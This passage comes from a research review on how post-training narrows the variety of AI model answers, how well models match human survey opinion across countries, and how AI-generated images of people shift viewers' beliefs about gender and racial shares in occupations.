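| Survey, US | 0.37 → 0.53 | 0.36 → 0.52 | 0.40 → 0.42 |
| Survey, Germany | 0.39 → 0.55 | 0.35 → 0.51 | 0.40 → 0.49 |
| Personality test | 0.42 → 0.46 | 0.29 → 0.56 | 0.60 → 0.44 |

The match got worse in 23 of 24 comparisons, including those with the first LLaMA and a smaller Llama 2. Japanese and American answers were 0.26 apart, and the aligned Gemma's answers were twice that far from the Americans'. The models' answers also became less varied, which suggests that their range of opinions had narrowed as well as shifted. Santurkar and colleagues had found a similar decline in the match with US opinion.

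The exception was GPT-3 on the personality test. Sorensen and colleagues urge caution about all their GPT-3 results because they couldn't confirm that the "before" model was the one OpenAI had started from. The models date from 2024 or earlier. The tests used short fixed answers, so they don't capture the balanced overviews that Lake and colleagues found in chat models' longer replies.

### Which stage of training narrows the answers

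Comparing a model before and after post-training shows the combined effect of several stages. Most developers begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to predict example replies, and then use preference training or other reinforcement learning. Parikh's one-word census, which grew from 44 models in July 2026 to 105 by October, also examined what each stage contributes.

In 28 of the 96 categories, a single word made up at least 80% of all the models' answers. Word frequency in ordinary text doesn't explain which answer was most common, since that answer was also the most frequent word in only 14 categories. "Potato" is a more frequent word than "carrot", for example, but made up only 4 of 828 answers when models had to name a vegetable. If models had chosen among the same answers in proportion to word frequency, the most common answer would have averaged a 12% share instead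 of 63%.

Parikh then gave the same 96 prompts to open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. The table gives the share of their answers that matched the most common answer among the 105 models.

| Model | Text prediction only | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 23% | 54% | 58% | 57% |
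| OLMo 3 7B | 25% | 37% | 43% | 42% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 5% | 22% | 19% | 18% |

In all three models, supervised fine-tuning produced most of the change, and preference training added little or slightly reversed it. Part of the change from fine-tuning came from the model learning to answer the question at all. The text predictors already leaned toward the winning word before fine-tuning. When Parikh compared the probabilities they gave to about six popular answers in each category, the winning word ranked first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance.

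These results limit how much the preference-training formula can explain the narrowing of one-word answers. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss as text prediction, so it should reproduce the frequencies in its example replies, and a narrow set of examples would produce a narrow model. Sometimes fine-tuning also leads a model to overuse a word that rarely appears in the examples. When asked to pick a word, OLMo 3.1 32B never answered "serendipity" before fine-tuning (0 of 199 answers) but did so 14% of the time afterward, although the word appeared in only 395 of about 2.15 million training examples. DPO then reduced its share to 7%, and reinforcement learning reduced it to 2%.

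Other evidence points to preference training. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite a study by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and DPO reduced it. After alignment, a model's answers all had essentially the same meaning on 40% to 79% of the questions in a truthfulness test. Liu compared the meanings of answers, while Parikh counted single words. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) cites further work in which the training stage that reduced variety the most differed between model families.

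The degree of narrowing also depends on choices developers make after the text-prediction phase. Two versions of DeepSeek's V3 model share the same base, but the earlier one gave the same answer all eight times in 35 of the 96 categories, while the later one did so in only 7. Step-by-step reasoning also made answers more conventional in 22 of 25 models that let users turn it off.

### Losing the opposing view

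A narrow default would matter less if users could easily get another view by asking. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested whether training makes models harder to steer this way. They used questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers from opposite ends of a cultural scale, such as individualism and collectivism. They trained copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 toward each end of six scales.

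During supervised fine-tuning, the models soon gave the favored answer to nearly all new questions, even about work and family, which the researchers had kept out of the training data. As training continued, they also became less able to answer from the opposite side when a prompt described that side and told them to follow it. DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF on Llama 3.1 had the same two effects, and a weaker penalty for moving away from the starting model made both effects stronger.

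To test whether the models had lost the ability to recognize the other side's answer or were refusing to give it, the researchers showed a model both answers and asked which one matched a described perspective. Performance fell at about the same rate as steerability, and refusals explained only a small share of the failures. The loss came later when models wrote answers in their own words. Some could still argue for the opposing view after they had stopped choosing it on multiple-choice questions.

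The damage was largely reversible. The researchers took Llama models whose recognition and steerability had fallen to near zero and briefly trained them to say which answer matched which perspective. Both scores rose above 90% on new questions, and the models mostly kept their trained defaults. This doesn't prove that lost recognition caused the failures, because the recognition prompts closely resembled the prompts that tested steerability.

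The main training runs were also harsher than ordinary preference training, since every example favored the same side. They show that one-sided training can weaken a model's grasp of the other side, but they don't measure how much this has happened in commercial chatbots. The risk is greatest for the proposal to let users choose a perspective, which works only if the model can still adopt perspectives its training didn't favor.

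### Models can also be too varied

Skobelev and colleagues challenge the idea that fine-tuning always makes answers too uniform. They measure variety by the chance that two answers to the same prompt match, and divide the model's figure by the population's:

R = Σ q(i)² / Σ p(i)²

For the inequality question, two people drawn at random agree 37.5% of the time. A model that always gives the most common answer has an R of 2.67, and one that gives the four answers equally often has an R of 0.67. The model's answers vary too little if R is above 1 and too much if it is below 1. An R of 1 doesn't guarantee that the model gives each answer as often as people do, since a model that gave D 55% of the time and A 10% would also score 1.

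The researchers tested four small models from the Gemma and Qwen families, already trained to follow instructions. On three large social surveys, three of the four models were too uniform, with typical ratios of 1.6 to 2.9. On programming problems, where the researchers measured how similar solutions were in structure, the ratios ran from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models were more varied than human programmers. Further fine-tuning on human answers moved the ratios toward 1, whether they started above or below it.

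A trained model can be less varied than the population or more varied. Random errors from a small training set make the model's distribution more uneven on average, which raises the chance that two draws from it match. But a model that starts out more varied than the population, and sees too little data to change much, will stay too varied. Both errors shrink as the model gets closer to the population. If the KL divergence from the population to the model is 0.01, the chance of a match in the model differs from the chance in the population by at most 10 percentage points.

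Their result applies to supervised fine-tuning on answers from the target population. More data doesn't remove the concentration caused by the preference-training objective, because sampling more raters doesn't change the exponent 1/β.

Parikh's census also includes a case of too much variety. When US students had to name a country, 66% said the United States. The models named it in only 2 of 820 answers and divided most of the rest among countries such as Japan, France and Canada.

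### Sharpening in image generators

Image generators can lose variety after training, when developers adjust how they produce each picture. Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues studied this in generative adversarial networks, an older type of generator that turns a random list of numbers into a picture (*Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race*, 2022). A technique called truncation moves each list toward the average list, which usually makes the picture look more realistic. A setting of 1 changes nothing, 0.5 moves the list halfway, and 0 produces the same average face every time.

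In one study, researchers trained generators on sets of faces with different racial mixes and had crowd workers label the results. Without truncation, the generated faces had roughly the same racial shares as the training photographs. One widely used training set was 69% white and 4% Black, by the workers' labels. When a generator trained on that set was used at a truncation setting of 0.5, the share of Black faces fell to 0%. When 80% of the training faces were Black, truncation increased the share of Black faces, so the effect depended on which group was in the majority. Crowd workers also rated the more truncated pictures as higher quality, which gives developers a reason to use truncation even though it reduces the share of minority faces.

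Newer generators such as Stable Diffusion use a different technique, guidance. At each step, the model predicts how to improve the picture with the prompt and without it, then exaggerates the difference between the two predictions. In an idealized form, this samples picture x for prompt c with probability

p(x | c) ∝ p(x) · p(c | x)^w

where p(c | x) measures how well the prompt fits the picture and w is the guidance strength. At w = 1 the model reproduces what it learned, and higher values favor pictures that fit the prompt most strongly. Suppose a model has learned equal numbers of pictures of men and women overall, but "a CEO" fits the pictures of men twice as well. Women then make up 33% of the CEOs at w = 1. At w = 7.5, a common setting for Stable Diffusion, they would make up less than 1%. Real generators only approximate this formula, but the effect could account for some of the stereotype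 amplification that Bianchi and colleagues found.

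## How closely models match human opinion

Researchers can use opinion surveys to measure how far a model's answers are from those of a real population. Most of this work builds on OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 questions that Santurkar and colleagues put to language models. The questions come from 15 polls by the Pew Research Center, a US survey organization, and the models' answers are compared with those of 60 groups, including Democrats, Mormons and people over 65. The alignment score is 1 minus the Wasserstein distance between the distributions of model and human answers (scaled to run from 0 to 1), averaged over all questions, so 1 means a perfect match on every question.

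A fairly high score is easy to get. If the inequality answers are treated as a four-step scale, a model that spread its responses equally across the four answers would score 0.77, and one that always gave the most common answer would score 0.73.

The nine models came from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. Each of the 60 groups was closer to the US public as a whole than any model was. Most models matched the public about as well as Democrats and Republicans match each other on climate change.

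OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which had gone through preference training, typically put more than 99% of its probability on one answer. It scored between 0.66 and 0.72 for groups ranging from very conservative to very liberal, while davinci, trained only to predict text, scored between 0.77 and 0.79. To find out whose opinions text-davinci-003's answers reflected, the researchers shifted each group's answers toward the most common one, as a low temperature would. The model's answers resembled the shifted answers of liberals and moderates. For example, they showed more than 99% approval for Joe Biden. The model therefore came close to giving modal answers, but only those of part of the public.

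When asked to answer as a member of a group, most models moved only slightly closer to that group's opinions, and they still matched some groups better than others. The researchers tried this with 22 groups on 500 contentious questions, describing each group in three ways and counting whichever description worked best. The group a model matched best also varied by topic. It was the same as the model's best-matched group overall on just 39% to 62% of topics, depending on the model.

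Santurkar and colleagues call OpinionQA "a probe rather than a benchmark" because matching some groups more closely could mean repeating racist views, and because no model can match both Democrats and Republicans on abortion.

*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023) extended the method beyond the US by testing Anthropic's Claude on a dataset called GlobalOpinionQA. Its questions come from Pew's international polls and the World Values Survey, an academic survey that covers dozens of countries. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) note in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* that translating the questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish did not bring Claude's answers closer to those of people who speak these languages.

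### Three ways to read a model's opinions

OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA both used token probabilities. Counting repeated samples gives roughly the same distribution if the model replies with one letter at a temperature of 1. A third method is to ask the model what percentage of a group would choose each answer.

Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, compared these methods on questions from OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA and on a new survey about people's interest in 235 books. They told each model which group to represent. For sampling, they asked for 30 answers in a single reply instead of using separate runs. The table gives the average total variation distance from the group's real answers, so lower numbers are better.

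| Model | Stated percentages | 30 answers in one reply | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | not tested |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| Anthropic Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | not tested |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |

Giving every answer an equal share would give an error of 0.363. All three models did worse than that when measured by token probabilities, although GPT-4's stated percentages were among the best results. A perfect sampler would still have an error of 0.115, because 30 answers can only approximate a distribution. This explains some of the gap between the first two columns, but not the large errors in the last.

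Ignorance doesn't fully explain the errors. In a simpler test, Meister and colleagues told models the exact probability that a biased coin would land heads and asked for a flip, and the token probabilities were still badly off. The models came much closer when they wrote out 30 flips or stated the percentages. Raising the temperature afterward roughly halved GPT-4's error on the surveys, to 0.273, but barely reduced Llama's.

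The percentages a model states are still only guesses. On the US opinion questions and the books, GPT-4 had an average error of 0.204, compared with 0.250 for crowd workers who guessed the percentages. Meister and colleagues don't find GPT-4's lower error encouraging, because people are known to be poor judges of what the other party believes, and nobody would base a social survey on such guesses.

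Three newer open models show the same gap. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) asked Qwen2.5 72B, Llama 3.1 70B and OLMo 3.1 32B to answer World Values Survey questions as a typical respondent from each of 66 countries and regions. On OpinionQA's alignment score, where higher is better, the percentages the models stated averaged 0.843 to 0.875, while their token probabilities averaged 0.765 to 0.804.

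The two methods often gave different top answers. For example, a model might state that 40% of people would choose A and 35% would choose B, but be most likely to answer B. When the prompt didn't name a country, the answer with the highest stated percentage was also the most probable letter on only 56% to 68% of questions, depending on the model. Naming a country made little difference.

Stated percentages scored higher than token probabilities because they were spread out more like human answers. They were no better overall at identifying the answer most people in a country gave. On a scale from 0 (everyone gives the same answer) to 1 (all answers are equally common), human opinion averaged 0.77. The stated percentages were slightly too flat, at 0.83 to 0.87, while the token probabilities were far too concentrated, at 0.17 to 0.51.

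Stated percentages are enough for a pollster's forecast, but token probabilities better predict what chatbot users will get when they ask for a one-letter answer.

Liu and colleagues suggest a weighted average of the model's token probabilities and its stated percentages. In tests on six models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the average had the same top answer as the token probabilities on 95.6% of questions, compared with 71.6% for the stated percentages alone. The average was slightly further from human opinion than the stated percentages were, with a total variation distance of 0.338 compared with 0.288. Averaging doesn't change how the model answers, so users would see the new distribution only if separate software drew answers from it.

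### Scores across countries and languages

A 2025 study by Liu and colleagues compared eight models' stated percentages for 66 countries and regions with people's answers there to 144 World Values Survey questions. GPT-5 had the highest average alignment score, 0.862. Scores varied by country. DeepSeek-R1's ranged from 0.897 for the United States and 0.895 for Chile to 0.788 for Myanmar and 0.786 for Egypt.

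Translating the prompts worked better here than it had for GlobalOpinionQA. Across eight languages and 10 countries, prompting in the local language improved the match in more than 82% of 240 comparisons. For China, the models' average score rose from 0.812 with English prompts to 0.837 with Chinese ones. Asking in English for Chinese people's answers worked about as well, at 0.836, and doing both raised the score to 0.859.

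*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on 101 questions, for 13 combinations of language and country. It compared four kinds of prompt. One only used the local language. The other three also named the country, as the home of the user, of a person the model should play, or of someone whose answer the model should predict. The table gives the average distance between the models' answers and people's answers, on a scale from 0 to 1.

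| Model | Language only | User's country | Play a person | Predict a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.341 | 0.336 | 0.313 | 0.270 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.319 | 0.292 | 0.291 | 0.293 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.348 | 0.324 | 0.309 | 0.291 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.345 | 0.324 | 0.297 | 0.283 |

Prediction gave the closest match for every model except Claude, which did about equally well with any of the three ways of naming the country. This fits Meister and colleagues' finding that models are better at describing a group than at answering as its members. The improvement was largest on subjects such as religion and gender roles, while questions about trust in institutions and democracy remained difficult. Gemini's figure for prediction is less certain than the others because the model gave usable answers to only 79% of the questions.

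These distances aren't comparable with the alignment scores above because Wedgwood and colleagues scored one answer per question against the full range of human answers. Even the best possible answer is some distance from that range unless everyone agrees. The same applies to *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026), which compares ten models with individual European survey respondents and reports average agreement of 0.581 to 0.745.

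The evidence on language is mixed. When Wedgwood and colleagues tested four models in the local language without naming a country, three gave answers slightly farther from the speakers' own than their English answers had been. Liu and colleagues used stated percentages instead of single answers, which may explain part of the difference in results.

A model's country of origin seems to matter little. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 did not match Chinese opinion especially well. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) tested small models from the United States, Poland and China on all three countries and found no home-country advantage for any of them. The Chinese model, Qwen3-4B, had its worst result on China. It was by far the smallest of the three, which could explain why it did worse than the others but not why it did worst on China.

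Models can also match opinion well on average but poorly on particular subjects. *Mind the Gap* (Shankar, S P and colleagues, 2026) compared models including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash with Pew surveys in 12 Asian countries and territories. The models generally matched opinion on broad social issues but misrepresented religious views, particularly those of minorities. Prompts in local languages reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

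### Flat opinion is easy to match

In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu and colleagues found that OLMo's stated percentages matched opinion in Mongolia better than opinion in all but one of the 66 countries and regions, although the model had seen almost no Mongolian text. Mongolian opinion is divided fairly evenly among the answers, so any model that spreads its percentages evenly will appear to match it. The table compares three models, prompted without a country, with a baseline that gives every answer an equal share.

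| | Mongolia | Myanmar | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.888 | 0.767 | 0.892 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.879 | 0.783 | 0.905 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.875 | 0.772 | 0.906 |
| Equal shares | 0.863 | 0.750 | 0.800 |

OLMo scores almost the same for Mongolia and the United States, but it beats equal shares by only 0.025 for Mongolia, compared with 0.092 for the United States. By this measure, it matches opinion in Mongolia hardly better than in Myanmar, which had one of the lowest scores.

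GPT-5's average of 0.862 across all countries is about the same as the equal-shares baseline for Mongolia alone. Judging by these three countries, the averages of 0.765 to 0.804 for token probabilities may be no better than equal shares.

When Liu and colleagues used their weighted average instead of stated percentages, Mongolia fell from second place to tenth for OLMo. They then checked the scores against the models' knowledge of everyday life in 11 countries. The weighted-average scores tracked this knowledge more closely than the stated-percentage scores in 10 of 12 comparisons. But all 12 comparisons used the same countries, so they are weaker evidence than 12 independent tests.

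The same problem affects comparisons between groups within a country. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) gave 43 models 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's annual American Community Survey. The models seemed to best match the groups whose answers were most evenly divided. They found the same pattern in the OpinionQA surveys and in about 2,300 questions from the surveys behind GlobalOpinionQA.

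This offers another explanation for one of OpinionQA's best-known results. Santurkar and colleagues found that all the models matched people over 65 and widowed people poorly, and noted that almost none of the raters in OpenAI's published account of its training were over 65. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that people over 65 had the least evenly divided answers of any age group, as did widowed people among marital statuses. A shortage of older raters also can't explain why models without preference training matched older people poorly, although older people may have written less of the web text those models learned from.

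### The order and form of the answers

Token probabilities also depend on how a question lists its answers. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that every model they tested was biased toward or against the letter A, whatever answer it stood for. In the census question about sex, the order of "male" and "female" could make the small model GPT-2 seem to represent a population with far too many or far too few women.

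To remove this bias, the researchers put the answers in many orders and averaged the results. Models trained only to predict text then gave nearly equal shares to every answer on almost every question, even questions that nearly all Americans answer the same way, such as whether they have given birth in the past year. Models trained to follow instructions varied more between questions but were still closer to equal shares than to the census. GPT-4, the best of them, was closer to the census on just 6 of the 25 questions.

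This can be consistent with the finding that text-davinci-003 put over 99% of its probability on one answer. A model that always picks the letter A puts all its probability on one answer in any single ordering, but gives every answer an equal share when averaged over all orderings. Santurkar and colleagues also changed the order of the answers and report that their results held up. However, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that most of the differences between models disappeared after averaging. A comparison that uses one fixed order may therefore partly measure the models' preferences among letters.

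How the model gives its answer affects how stable that answer is. In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) used ten open models to simulate 32 million answers by US and German survey respondents. They reversed the order of the answer options and tried them with and without letter or number labels. They used Fleiss's kappa to measure how often a simulated person's answer stayed the same, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. For the largest models, kappa was 0.27 when the researchers read the probabilities of the first token, 0.60 when the model stated percentages, and 0.74 when software made the model write out one of the allowed answers. Stated percentages best matched the distribution of answers in each group.

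The format of a question can also change a model's answers. Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, rewrote 158 OpinionQA questions about gender, along with items from a test of bias, as multiple-choice questions, agreement scales and open questions. Changing the format altered the results for three small models and sometimes reversed their rankings. In one example, a boy is afraid of failing because math is too hard, while a girl finds the class too easy. When asked who is bad at math, Gemma 3 12B chose "Undetermined" from a list and strongly disagreed that the boy was, but answered "The boy" when it could reply freely.

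### Errors that cancel out

In Wu and Bodhwani's example, a model matched a whole population exactly while reversing the opinions of the two groups within it. A model can also match the population while exaggerating the difference between groups. Suppose a country is half Democrats and half Republicans, and a policy is supported by 70% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans. If a model estimates 90% and 10%, its national total is still correct at 50%, but its estimate for each group is off by 20 points.

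Models exaggerate differences in this way. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) gave models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real survey respondents and had them answer the same questions. It tested the open models Qwen3.8 27B and Gemma 4 on three US surveys, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol on one of the three. The gap between simulated Democrats and Republicans was 1.4 to 2.2 times the real one. Party also explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in the models' answers as in people's.

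GPT-6.1 Sol had the largest excess on both measures, and answers within each of its simulated parties varied less than half as much as those within the real parties. It answered all of a person's questions in one reply, whereas the researchers read the open models' answers one question at a time. That may have made its simulated people more consistent, so the comparison doesn't show that more capable models are worse at matching human opinion.

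The exaggeration extends beyond politics. In Meister and colleagues' survey about books, when models answered as Democrats, 25% of their answers about whether they would read a book were "very likely", about twice the real figure of 12%. Giving the models the group's real answers to five similar questions greatly reduced this error.

Simulated people can match the national percentages on every question and still be unrealistic, because their answers to unrelated questions are too strongly correlated. Real opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and health care for veterans, are only weakly correlated. In Bang and colleagues' simulations, these correlations were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strong as people's. After the researchers adjusted every question to match the national percentages, the correlations in one survey were still 1.5 and 2.4 times the human level.

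Raising the temperature or telling the model to avoid party stereotypes weakened these correlations, but only by making each simulated person answer more randomly. Most real people give the same answer when asked again ten days later, but with these changes, Qwen's simulated people were only 33% to 59% as consistent.

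## What people want to see and how outputs change beliefs

Opinion surveys can show how far a model's answers are from a population's, but not whether users want them to be closer. In an experiment published in August 2026, Richter and colleagues asked users directly about pictures of people.

### Which gender shares people find appropriate

The 719 participants resembled the US population in age, sex and ethnicity. Each first answered 15 questions about proportions in the United States, such as how many out of 10 firefighters are men. Six covered the groups in the study: CEOs, firefighters, nurses, kindergartners, thieves and terrorists. The other nine, on subjects such as depression, disguised the study's purpose. Each participant then saw 11 AI-generated images of one of these groups. Every image showed 10 people, from 0 to 10 of them women, and participants indicated which proportion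 of women they found appropriate.

In 26% of responses, people wanted a share that exactly matched their own estimate of the real one. They chose an even split, despite believing that one sex was more common, in only 5%. In 12%, they wanted the less common sex to be in the majority. In another 14%, they wanted to see only the more common sex, although they knew that the group included both.

About half of all responses kept the more common sex in the majority but differed from the person's own estimate. Two-thirds of these were off by one person out of ten. After 15 questions, some participants may have forgotten their earlier answers, so Richter and colleagues treat 26% as a minimum for population matching. Counting everyone who came within one person of their own estimate raises the figure to nearly 60%, but that includes people who estimated nine men and deliberately chose ten.

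| Group | Average estimate of men | Same as own estimate | Even split | Less common sex in the majority | Less lopsided than estimate | More lopsided than estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEO | 80% | 18% | 5% | 16% | 43% | 12% |
| Firefighter | 82% | 32% | 4% | 10% | 14% | 37% |
| Nurse | 24% | 26% | 9% | 12% | 29% | 18% |
| Kindergartner | 21% | 30% | 3% | 8% | 21% | 33% |
| Terrorist | 85% | 24% | 3% | 13% | 23% | 32% |
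| Thief | 73% | 26% | 4% | 12% | 14% | 31% |

The rows leave out the 3% to 13% of participants who thought the group was evenly split or misjudged which sex was more common. "Kindergartner" presumably means a kindergarten teacher, since participants thought about four in five were women.

For CEOs, nurses and terrorists, participants' average preference was significantly closer to an even split between men and women than their average estimate was. The difference was largest for CEOs. On average, participants thought 20% of CEOs were women but wanted about 34% in the pictures. The preferred share is close to women's share of all US chief executives (33.0%) but far above their share of Fortune 500 CEOs, so whether pictures that match official figures would satisfy people depends on which chief executives those figures cover.

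Men and women gave similar answers, as did people with high and low scores on a scale of sexist attitudes. People's beliefs about the actual share of men in a group mattered more. After controlling for whether the group was mostly male and whether people disapproved of it, a 10-point difference in the estimated share of men was associated with a difference of about 4.5 points in the preferred share.

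The design may have favored realism, because participants had to think about real proportions before saying what they preferred. Each image also showed ten people, so participants could see the whole distribution, which someone who asks for one picture of a CEO can't. The experiment covered only sex, in one country, so its results may not hold for race.

Richter and colleagues also distinguish what users prefer from what is justified. They argue that designers may have good reasons to depart from users' preferences, but should then state the values behind that choice.

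### More support for equality as a policy

A different question produced much more support for equal shares. In *Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans’ Implicit Bias*, Sim, Brigham and colleagues (2025) asked 525 US adults how image generators should show men and women at work. Of these, 44% chose accurate proportions, 32.4% chose equal numbers, and 18.3% said it didn't matter. Another 4% chose showing more women than men to reduce inequality, and 1.3% chose exaggerating the real gap.

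The wording probably explains part of the difference between 32.4% and 5%. A person can support equality as a general rule and still choose seven men when looking at pictures of firefighters. Richter and colleagues also counted only exact five-five splits as equality, so they excluded anyone who moved most of the way from their estimate to an even split.

Preferences also depended on what people had just seen. Before choosing a policy, participants viewed generated pictures of either objects, equal numbers of men and women at work, or people in jobs unusual for their sex. Women who had seen only objects most often chose accurate proportions, while women in the other two groups most often chose equal numbers. Men mostly chose accuracy whatever they had seen. Developers who survey users about their preferences may therefore partly be measuring the effect of earlier outputs.

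People who have to pick a single picture tend to prefer a typical one. In *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*, Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015) asked people to choose an image of a worker for a business presentation from eight search results. They were more likely to choose a man for a job held mostly by men and a woman for a job held mostly by women. They also rated sets of results higher when the sets contained more of the majority sex. This supports the modal target more than population matching, because one picture can't show a proportion.

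*Stereotypes in Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content* (Gao, Xia and Zhong, 2025) reports five experiments, with 2,994 US adults, on choices among generated pictures of people of different sexes and races. Participants were more likely to choose a stereotypical picture when more of the available pictures were stereotypical. Download counts would therefore be a poor guide to what people want.

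### How search results change beliefs

Kay and colleagues also tested whether pictures change what people believe about jobs. Participants estimated the percentage of women in a job and returned two weeks later. They then saw eight search results with a proportion of women that the researchers had set, and estimated again. On average, the second estimate followed this formula, with every share written as a number from 0 to 1:

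new estimate = 0.074 + 0.803 × old estimate + 0.070 × share of women in the pictures

Someone who first said 30% would be expected to say 31.5% after seeing only men and 38.5% after seeing only women, a difference of 7 percentage points. For pictures of US chief executives, showing an even split instead of the actual share of women would raise the estimate by only about 1 point, while showing an even split instead of all men would raise it by 3.5 points. After one viewing, the choice between population matching and equal shares therefore hardly matters for beliefs, and the modal target makes a larger difference. People's first estimates were already fairly accurate, which left less room for pictures to change them.

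Pictures had a stronger effect when people knew almost nothing about the job. Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022), in *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, showed 130 people in the US supposed search results for chandlers, drapers, perukers (wig makers) and lapidaries (gem cutters). Some sets contained nine men for every woman, and others had equal numbers. Before seeing any pictures, participants mostly guessed that these workers were men. Afterward, they said a woman was the more likely worker 58% of the time for the equal sets and 31% of the time for the male-dominated ones.

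Participants also chose between a male and a female applicant for each job, and they chose the woman more often after seeing the equal sets. In a second experiment with 137 people, sets that were 70% women led participants to expect women in the job and to think that employers would hire them.

The researchers took their proportions from Google searches for "person" in different countries. The results showed more men in countries with greater gender inequality, and the researchers suggest that society, algorithms and users may reinforce one another's biases. Their experiments support the claim that seeing the pictures affects hiring choices, but only in an imaginary labor market and immediately after people saw the pictures. Participants also had less information than an employer reading a résumé would have.

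In *Online images amplify gender bias*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) had 423 people look up pictures of 22 occupations in Google Images, look up text about them in Google News, or look up unrelated things such as apples. People who searched for pictures then associated the occupations more strongly with one sex, by 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. Searching for text made no difference. Three days later, only the picture group still differed from the control group on a test of unconscious associations, although the researchers call their results on that test suggestive.

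The main reason is that text can leave out a person's sex, while a photograph usually shows it. A chatbot that writes "the doctor" without a pronoun avoids choosing between base rates, uniform outputs and modal answers, but an image generator has to choose.

### Experiments with generated pictures

Newer studies use AI-generated pictures, and some cover race. In *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024) showed US participants six generated pictures of a chef, dietitian or journalist. Either all six people were white, or each belonged to a different racial group. Participants then estimated what percentage of people in that job in the US are white. Those who saw the mixed set gave lower estimates than people who had seen no pictures, while the all-white set had no significant effect.

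For accountants, mathematical scientists and tailors, pictures showing only men raised estimates of the share of men, and pictures showing an even mix of men and women lowered them. In similar experiments, pictures changed estimates of how many Middle Eastern men have beards and how many Middle Eastern women cover their heads. Telling participants that the pictures came from AI rather than an artist made no significant difference, so labels alone may not stop people from treating generated pictures as evidence.

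AlDahoul and colleagues describe the lower estimates as reduced bias, but a lower estimate is more accurate only if the original one was too high. Giving six racial groups equal shares makes one person in six white, far below the white share of the US population. Seeing enough of these pictures could replace one false belief with another. The experiment also asked participants to name the race of each person they saw, which would have made them pay more attention to race than most people do when looking at an illustration.

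Sim and colleagues found weaker effects in three experiments with 1,881 people in total. Participants used what they thought was a new image generator, which displayed four pictures for each of 12 jobs. They then took a timed word-sorting test that measured how much more strongly they associated brilliance with men than with women. A score of zero means no difference, and higher scores mean a stronger association with men. The table shows the average scores.

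| Pictures shown for each job | Closest target | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, objects only | None | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Four of the typical sex | Mode | 0.18 | | |
| Three typical, one not | Population matching, roughly | 0.15 | | |
| Two men, two women | Equal shares | 0.22 | | 0.17 |
| Four of the less typical sex | Deliberate over-representation | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

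Stereotypical pictures didn't strengthen the association, and pictures with equal numbers of men and women didn't weaken it. Completely reversing the stereotype weakened the association in the first study. In the second, the score was significantly lower only in comparison with people who had used no generator (0.18), and in the third the effect disappeared. Sim and colleagues note that the third study ran in February 2025, shortly after the presidential inauguration, when people may have been tired of news about diversity, but chance is at least as good an explanation. None of the pictures changed what participants said they believed about men, women and brilliance.

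These results are compatible with the changes in estimated job shares. A set of pictures gives direct, if weak, evidence about who does a job, but little evidence about which sex is more brilliant. There is therefore better support for using equal shares or over-representation to change people's estimates than to reduce prejudice.

Written stereotypes may work in a similar way. Allan, Azcona and colleagues varied the gender stereotypes in AI-written character descriptions (*Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*). They conclude that such text can amplify people's existing bias, but that text written with safeguards can also eliminate or even reverse that bias.

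### A loop between pictures and expectations

If people want pictures that match their beliefs, and pictures change their beliefs, the two effects can reinforce each other. Richter and colleagues call for research on this loop. The closest experimental evidence is in Glickman and Sharot's *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024).

In one experiment, 50 people judged whether groups of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy on average. Half of the groups were sadder, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition network trained on their answers chose "more sad" 65% of the time. When new participants repeatedly saw the network's answers after giving their own, the share of their initial answers that were "more sad" rose from 50% to 61%. The bias didn't grow when people learned from other people instead.

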